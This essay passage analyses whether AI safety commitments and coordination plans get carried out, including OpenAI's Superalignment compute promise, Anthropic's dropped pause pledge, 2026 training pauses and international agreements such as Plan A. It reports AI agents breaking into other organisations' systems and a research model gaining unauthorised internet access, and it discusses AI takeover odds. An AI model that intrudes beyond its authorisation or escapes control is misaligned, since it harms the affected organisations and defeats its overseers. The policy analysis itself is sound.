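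One commenter would have been very surprised if the two companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed view or no document setting it out. For a planner, a company that lacks either one has no plan. Fifty employees can each have a strategy without being committed to any of them, just as the climate scientists' shared belief doesn't commit them to anything.

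### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. This was a costly promise because computing power is expensive and every research team wants more of it.

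By May 2024 both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people who knew the team's work told *Fortune* that it never got anything close to 20%, and that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions. Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

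One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The share that the *New Yorker* reported would break the promise on the first two readings but not on the third. On the third reading, the team could receive almost nothing for three years, so it would have little ground for complaint in the first.

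The company also reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so a four-year promise depended on about 16 rounds of budgeting, much as the Oakland programme depended on its clearances. The team had to argue for its share in every round, and in November 2023 it lost Sutskever, who Kahn's sources said was the only member with enough standing in the company to do so successfully. Five of them said the team's access to compute got worse after that month, while another said the problems had been there from the start.

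Organisational dysfunction probably doesn't explain the refusals. According to Kahn's sources, the executives who refused the requests for compute included the chief technology officer, and they had the authority to say yes. They seem to have wanted the compute for other things. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they were grateful to him and that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model.

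Leike had helped to write the announcement and ran alignment at the company, but he couldn't direct the compute, so for him, too, the promise was a forecast of what other people would do. In his last posts, quoted in Goldman (2024), he urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them. As in the chemist's speech, he didn't give any particular person a task.

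People outside the company knew even less, because only insiders could see how it allocated its chips. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, the company had never enforced it, and it was changing its paperwork. Still, the public did not learn that the promise had failed until the team was gone.

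### When the staff overruled the board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board belonged to the non-profit foundation that controlled the company, and it had clear authority to do this. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever then said publicly that he "deeply regretted" his part. According to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), Altman returned within a week and purged the board. Sutskever and several others who had voted against him gave up their seats. Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* article adds that Altman's allies have since filled the board, and that an independent investigation of the allegations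 against him produced no written report.

The staff did what Wentworth says organisations of more than ten people almost never do. Hundreds of people wanted the same thing and got it within days. They had advantages that the chemist's ten laboratories lack. Signing the letter took a minute, nobody had to resign to sign it, and employees could see the list of names grow. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so their threat to leave was believable. Many also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

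The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so the episode isn't a test of what happens when directors try to stop a dangerous project, but it does show that a board's authority depends on the staff. Pettit's group agents need members who go along with the procedures, and OpenAI's staff could refuse and take most of the company's value with them. A plan that relies on directors to halt a profitable project therefore also relies on the employees, who may lose money if it stops. They might accept a halt more readily from a chief executive they trusted than from a board they barely knew, but the crisis is no evidence either way.

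### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of if-then rules. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic said in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

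Anthropic carried out part of this. In May 2025 it activated the third of its safety levels, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold. This level included better security against model theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters, and that it could put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost.

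On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It attributed the change to "a collective action problem" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so the pledge was never tested and nobody can say whether the company would have paused.

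Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Government action had been slow. Some of the safeguards it might need later, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

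Many people thought the pledge was binding, but earlier versions contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the misunderstanding. Anyone who read the clause in 2025 already had reason to doubt that the company would stop in a close race.

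The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is close to Wentworth's advice, but the obvious drawback is that many of the most demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though this promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation the company said it was preparing for.

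Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent governments a striking signal, and other companies may now weaken their own rules. But they already thought a real pause was unlikely, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They ended up more positive than they began, partly because the new policy requires regular public reports on risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes a harsher view among people who follow the company closely. Many of them think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

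The two sides disagree about whether an honest retreat is better than a promise that might have shamed Anthropic into stopping. On either view, the pledge was weak evidence that the company would stop. Anthropic also lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so a planner who relies on it has to check which one is in force.

Wentworth's picture of companies drifting with prevailing ideas fits this history fairly well. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. When Anthropic retreated in 2026, one of its reasons was that politics had shifted towards competition and growth. But this account can explain almost any decision afterwards, and it would not have helped much in predicting what came next.

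### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training on its own six months after Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, names two developments behind the company's concern. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for *TIME* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. A *Fortune* headline said the pause lasted two weeks.

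In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. The company used the time to test and repair its defences. On 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders could confirm the pause more easily than the work on OpenAI's defences.

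OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, a decision that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists under 28 September. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it delayed 6.1 to have more time to meet its safety criteria. The company lost about seven weeks, a real loss in a fast-moving market, but it kept the product line.

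On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would also delay pre-training its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to working on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

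Anthropic chose to delay for six weeks eleven days after it listed its shares and raised about $81 billion, so commercial pressure does not always prevent a delay. A company with that much new money can also afford to wait more easily than most. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and it delayed anyway, which is another reason to put little weight on whether a written promise is in place.

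Larger decisions were still under discussion. According to an Axios report relayed by Exame, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at both companies described proposals to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly supported a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, but neither company had adopted these ideas as a general policy.

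The companies were slower to tell other people about dangers. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed files on an Australian government portal, but it didn't tell the government until 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. By then it had told the public about its August pause. A company needs time to establish what happened, and OpenAI was reviewing a great deal of past activity. It eventually informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But until an organisation knows about an intrusion, it can't check what else has happened to its files.

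Other developers also had trouble with the first step, noticing an intrusion. According to KTVU, Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. In September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, Google reported that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May.

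OpenAI also promised more outside scrutiny than it delivered. On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November but argues that they fall short of that pledge. The evaluators get the access each evaluation needs, not employee-level access. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is still much more access than the Superalignment team's outside supporters had in 2023, when nobody outside the company could check the compute.

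### Which decisions the companies carried out

| Decision | Intended length | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its compute | Four years | Other teams wanted the chips | Reportedly never came close |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Permanent | Staff threatened to leave | Reversed within a week |
| Anthropic adds its third level of safeguards | Indefinite | Its own published rules | Done in May 2025 |
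| Anthropic pledges to pause if safeguards fall behind | Indefinite | Competitors | Withdrawn before use |
| OpenAI pauses training, twice | Until it had improved its defences | Its agents' intrusions and escapes | Done, for two weeks and 11 days |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it met safety criteria | Its own researchers' concerns | Successor released after seven weeks |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks | No incident, by its own account | Under way when announced |

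Companies mostly carried out decisions that executives could make themselves and complete within weeks. The decisions that failed either had to be kept up for years or set the leaders against people they needed. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards are the exception, since they were meant to last and followed no public scandal, but the company could adopt them without falling behind.

These are seven cases from two companies, and the companies chose which pauses to announce. The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effect of timing. In 2023 the dangers were mostly predictions, while by August 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Perhaps OpenAI would now keep a four-year promise. No frontier developer has yet stopped for a year while its competitors carried on, so a plan that needs one to do so has no precedent.

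The cases support Wentworth's conclusion better than they support his reason for it. When OpenAI's executives wanted training to stop, it stopped, and when they turned down the alignment team's requests, the team did not get what it had asked for. The company had several thousand people and could still act on what its leaders wanted, but the leaders often wanted something different from the planner, or wanted the same thing only shortly after an incident.

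An outsider can still do more than write "the lab should pause". Anthropic said that unclear test results had weakened its case for action by other companies and governments, so a researcher who designs a test with a clear answer makes the danger harder to miss and dispute. She doesn't need anyone's permission to design it, but she still has to forecast whether a company will run it. The *Wall Street Journal* had no authority over Google, but Google disclosed its three intrusions after the newspaper asked.

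## AI safety plans that rely on companies and governments acting together

Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause because a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. One remedy is for all the companies to stop together, or for governments to make them stop. Such plans need many more participants, and each can raise the same worry about the others. To judge such a plan, a reader needs to know who has to act, what the people who proposed it control, what they expected others to do, and what happened.

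### The case for trying

In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that many people she knew thought advanced AI might kill everyone, yet few had seriously considered trying to delay it. They were willing to spend a career on the mathematics of alignment but thought it was hopeless to try to persuade people to hold back from building advanced AI.

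Grace pointed out that people often leave valuable technology undeveloped. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and strep A vaccines, which she says American regulators kept out of human trials for about 30 years. In the 1970s, biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Countries have also mostly avoided engineering human embryos, even though no treaty on it covers every country.

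Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" sounds like a group plan, but one person can carry out many of the measures it lists. For example, a researcher can turn down a job that would speed up AI, or draft precautions for laboratories to adopt.

She also questioned the idea that AI is an arms race, in which each side must race because the other will. Whether it is one depends on the payoffs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries can each race or hold back. Coming first is worth 100, and coming second is worth less. If both race, each is equally likely to come first, but there is a 50% chance that they lose control of the AI and both get nothing. If only one races, it comes first, and the risk of losing control is 30%. If both hold back, either may come first, and the risk is 5%.

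| What second place is worth | Rival races: race / hold back | Rival holds back: race / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 / 14 | 70 / 57 |
| 50 | 37.5 / 35 | 70 / 71.25 |
| 80 | 45 / 56 | 70 / 85.5 |

The first row is Olson's problem, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both held back. The second row is a stag hunt, in which a country should hold back if it expects its rival to. In the third row, a country does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether a slowdown is possible, if one expects the runner-up to share in the benefits and the other expects it to be dominated.

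Most of Grace's examples are technologies that no rich company or army badly wanted, whereas AI already earns its developers a lot of money. The first people she persuaded to stop would probably be the most careful ones. Chips would also pile up during a pause, so whoever restarted could leap ahead. thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Tom Davidson and Curt Tigges raised this worry again in 2026. These doubts don't show that slowing down is impossible, but they are reasons to ask who would slow down first and how the others would respond.

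### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

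The institute controlled the text and could choose whom to ask to sign it, but a pause depended on companies that had just seen ChatGPT become a huge success. None of the leading companies announced one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a new developer, xAI, that July.

In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so for a while the company seemed to be doing roughly what the signatories wanted. But he also criticised the letter and gave no sign that it had changed the company's plans, so the timing alone does not show that the letter caused a pause.

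Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said six months later that he had wanted to make it acceptable to talk about the dangers. That was a much easier goal, and the letter may have helped. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, but ChatGPT had caught the attention of governments too, and it is hard to separate the two influences. An official's explanation that the letter had changed a decision would be better evidence.

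In October 2025 the institute tried again with a much shorter text. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should be built only once it was proven safe, or never.

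The 2025 statement didn't specify who should impose the ban or when. That probably made it easier to sign, since a conservative broadcaster and a computer scientist would disagree about which body should have such power. Without a date, the plan was also harder to test than the earlier call for a six-month pause, which anyone could see had failed by September 2023. By October 2026 neither the United States nor China, the countries with the leading developers, had adopted a ban.

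### The plan that people carried out

Besides the public letters, AI safety researchers had a quieter strategy. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective posted on LessWrong in April, describes it as it stood in mid-2024. The first step was to buy time, mainly through voluntary company policies such as Anthropic's. The second was to build AI systems that were useful for research but weak enough to control. The third was for people to use those systems to find technical and political solutions. This last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to "wing it".

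The strategy assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies might agree to conditions under which they would stop. So its supporters worked at Anthropic, developed tests for dangerous abilities, and studied ways to control current models. According to the retrospective, the community largely did its part.

The second instalment of *Have we already lost?* lists what went wrong. Other companies wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, and many of them did not mention withdrawing a model. xAI had plausibly already broken its own policy. Anthropic loosened its rules, and the new American administration openly opposed much of what the AI safety field wanted.

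This looks like the pattern Wentworth would expect, in which planners do their own steps and other people don't do theirs. But the researchers' own ambitious attempts to understand how AI models work internally, or to prove things about their behaviour, had not produced major results either. AI was also improving fast, which left less time for every step. The case therefore can't show that relying on companies was the main mistake.

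The retrospective expressed doubt that companies would stop when they saw dangerous capabilities. Four months later, OpenAI paused some training, partly because of early evidence that a model might cross a threshold in the company's written rules. This weakens part of the retrospective's conclusion, but the pause lasted two weeks, far less time than the 2024 plan was meant to provide.

The retrospective answers its own question with "no", though its author is more pessimistic than in 2024. One reader remarked that it describes the plan of people around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, rather than the whole field's. The retrospective defines losing as the outcome passing outside the safety community's control, and another reader objected that other people might still steer events well. This objection points to an ambiguity in "we", since planners can lose all influence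 over an outcome that turns out fine.

### Pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Employees have a power that outsiders lack. OpenAI's staff, for example, reversed a board decision within days by threatening to leave, but asking governments to act uses little of that power.

Governments would also need to know what to do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found good evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research by itself, but were less sure how dangerous this would be. If pacing AI development became necessary, they proposed first defining thresholds for severe risk, then giving any company that crossed one incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work on safety or on spreading existing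 AI. They warned that none of this could happen without preparation now.

One AI safety plan leaves open whether the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the harms, so it recommends measures that would cost little or be useful even if the danger proved small. These include better information for the government and technology that lets countries check each other's AI work. A government could adopt many of them without waiting for a rival. Officials would still have to act, but they would have to do less than under a moratorium, and the measures would be useful even if countries never reached a larger agreement.

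On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Each step needed more people to agree than the one before. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could take alone. Altman promised to match that commitment.

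The second step is harder because it has to include companies that would rather keep going. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds large models, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Companies that agree to hold back products may also break competition law, so they would probably want a government's permission first.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each company can meet its commitments without waiting for the others, and the accord doesn't require any of them to slow down. That makes them more likely to comply, but compliance would not solve the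 problem Anthropic described in February.

Earlier promises to the White House give some idea of what to expect from the new accord. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 had signed by the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, so these scores are probably a little low. Under the new accord, an auditor could reduce that uncertainty if the company let it publish unfavorable findings.

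### Washington and Beijing

Any worldwide slowdown would need China too. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss the loss of control over AI. The Chinese side treated that danger as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American restrictions on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap.

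Later that year, in Peru, both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither had an obvious reason to use AI for this anyway, so they probably gave up little by agreeing.

The United States and China mistrust each other. Before Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, his adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that America could not verify any promise China made. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) also quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible". She wanted the leaders only to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

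Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to a continuing dialogue about AI, which the Americans called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans said the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Another exchange was due by November. Governments can tell each other about an accident without much trust, but a limit on development would require each to believe that the other was keeping to it.

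The idea behind this agreement predates the employees' letter in July and Amodei's essay. Officials were already exploring such a channel in May, alarmed by Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model. The word "pacing" spread from the July letter to an OpenAI post in August and then to Amodei's essay, which fits Wentworth's picture of companies drifting with the ideas around them. But OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that July, which is a simpler explanation for much of what the companies did next.

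### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is the most detailed plan for governments to act together. The project's small group of forecasters had predicted in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario, that the race to build AI smarter than people would end in extinction or permanent rule by a few. The new scenario, Plan A, begins with a 2029 deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 until 2040, makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up. Each side could also destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed.

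Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments don't have to trust each other, because the deal works through chips, which are hard to hide:

1. The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
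3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

The group estimates that a government secretly training AI on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is one reason for a deadline, and another is that treaties break down. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. So the two countries would use the delay to develop AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it in secure data centres, and have it work on alignment.

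The authors control only what they write and whom they brief. In their scenario, China behaves as the authors think it would, including trying to cheat, while America is wise "by narrative fiat", in Alexander's phrase. The authors assumed that America would make a good offer and forecast how China would respond.

*AI 2040* calls itself a recommendation and uses the word "prediction" only for what would follow if governments adopted it. It also tests its proposal by what it calls scenario scrutiny, which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. This is close to Wentworth's relaxation, and the constraint dropped here is the need to explain how America comes to make the offer. The introduction addresses that with "If enough people do likewise, it can happen", which is nearly the pattern Metanexus mocked.

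Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has a better answer. In an interview reported in tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, he predicts that a president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. Alexander makes the same argument, citing the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. If this forecast is right, the group can write the plan now and will need only one receptive government later.

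The offer would also be hard to make. In his critique *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman argues that Washington would refuse the terms that would attract Beijing, which are access to American methods and time to catch up. If the deal protected America's lead, he argues, China would see it as containment. Alexander himself lists the chance to swap a losing position for an enforced tie among China's reasons to agree. In terms of the earlier table, the disagreement is about how good second place is.

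The scenario's 2029 deal may also come too late to prevent the full automation of AI research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives his median forecast for that automation as the end of 2028, whereas in the scenario it would have happened in 2030 without the deal. The group wants something like Plan A adopted soon for this reason, but that would require the current American government to take part, which the scenario doesn't rely on.

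Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was, and that nobody had a better plan. thezvi adds that every detailed story about the future is improbable, including the true one. That is correct, but it is a better defense of the story's details than of its main steps. If 40 different routes to a workable deal each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of a deal would be about 20%, even though each route looked absurd. If all 40 needed the same unlikely American decision, the total chance would be much lower.

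Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, thinks it is unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a worse version would still help. Nate Soares doubts that it would work as written, but hopes that trying it would produce evidence frightening enough to persuade leaders to stop altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty that would impose a halt directly. They think it would be technically sufficient today but concede that the political will does not exist.

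All of these agreements need a reliable way to check what happens inside a foreign data centre. Alexander estimates that the technology would take one or two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants to organisations that are building it. Fist and Khan want the American government to support it too. It would also answer David Sacks's complaint that promises from China can't be verified. Engineers can work on it before any treaty exists, and their work would be useful for many different treaties, so it comes close to what Wentworth calls a robust bottleneck. But it wouldn't help with a government that didn't want a deal.

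### Preparing for less political will

Greenblatt had used the letters A to D differently in October 2025, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. His letters describe how much political will there turns out to be, so that people can prepare for each case, whereas the AI Futures Project's letters name courses the United States could choose, such as a deal with China (A), sabotaging rivals to buy time (B), or racing (D). His Plan A also involves a strong international agreement, but it isn't a scenario with dates. He gave rough odds for each case and for AI systems then seizing control from people. He also added a fifth case, E, for almost no political will.

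| Case | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Chance of this case | Chance of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, together | About ten years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government, to protect its companies' lead | One to three years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company | Much of a lead of two to nine months | 25% | 20% |
| D | 10 to 30 people inside that company | Very little | 45% | 45% |
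| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

Much as Wentworth advises, Greenblatt forecasts what the groups will do and then looks for the best action in each case. Each case requires fewer people to cooperate than the one before. In case D, a few employees need about 3% of the company's computing power. Even that may be optimistic, because OpenAI's alignment team reportedly got less.

People in the industry seem to expect something nearer to D than C. Kokotajlo once asked about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answers were about three months and a third of it, which would leave about one month for safety. The poll was an informal show of hands, and the speaker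 or their neighbours may have influenced people's answers.

Greenblatt's figures are guesses, but they can be used to compare campaigning with preparing. Multiplying each case's chance by its risk and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from case D to case A would lower the overall risk by 0.38 points. If better preparation cut the risk within case D from 45% to 40%, the overall risk would fall by 2.25 points, about as much as if a campaign had made the international agreement six points more likely. Whether to campaign or prepare depends on which of these changes a particular person can help to bring about.

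Whether a plan deserves more effort also depends on how many people are already working on it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that an unlikely plan can still be worth working on if few people are doing so. For example, a plan with 1,000 people might have a 40% chance of success, and one more person might add 0.01 percentage points. A second plan with 20 people might have a 4% chance, and one more person might add 0.05 points. A newcomer should join the second plan, although it will probably fail.

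A plan may have few supporters because extra people make no difference to it. Campaigns can have thresholds, like the crowds in Granovetter's model, where each person joins only after enough others have. The twenty-first member may therefore add nothing unless hundreds follow. Someone considering a treaty campaign has to predict whether those later members will join, while an engineer can build and hand over a better inspection device without them.

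### Acting alone with a powerful AI

Some people have responded to these difficulties by looking for a plan that doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "pivotal act" for a single action that would permanently improve humanity's prospects. His usual example was using an advanced AI to destroy all the specialised chips that other developers would need. He used it to illustrate the scale required and did not propose doing it.

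Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, objected to this way of thinking in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). His first objection was that planning such an act has effects long before anyone carries it out. If a company plans to shut down everyone else's AI by force, rival companies and governments that find out have good reason to fear the company, and to race or fight it. The plan would also damage trust inside the company, because staff would be building something for a few colleagues to use against the rest of the world.

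Critch also rejected the argument that a pivotal act is necessary because governments are incompetent. Its supporters point out that outsiders have done little about AI so far. Critch replied that outsiders would have much better evidence if a company really had an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act. The company could show them what the AI can do, help them understand it, and leave enforcement to people with the authority for it. He thought many people acting through legitimate institutions could achieve the same result without a unilateral act.

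A pivotal act also needs a group, because hundreds of people would have to build the AI, keep it secret and make it obey before anyone could use it. Someone who expects nearly all organisations of more than ten people to fail at what their members want should not expect this one to succeed. A researcher outside the company who counts on a careful company to do it is also relying on a group. If several companies planned a pivotal act, the one most wrongly confident in its AI would be the most likely to go ahead, because of the unilateralist's curse.

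Mythos was a small test of Critch's second argument. Before it appeared, the Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing the AI talks with China, according to Sullivan. Within weeks of its debut, officials were discussing an emergency channel with Beijing. So a demonstration of what AI could do changed what the government was willing to discuss. But in September the administration still opposed a slowdown, partly because it didn't believe China would keep to one.
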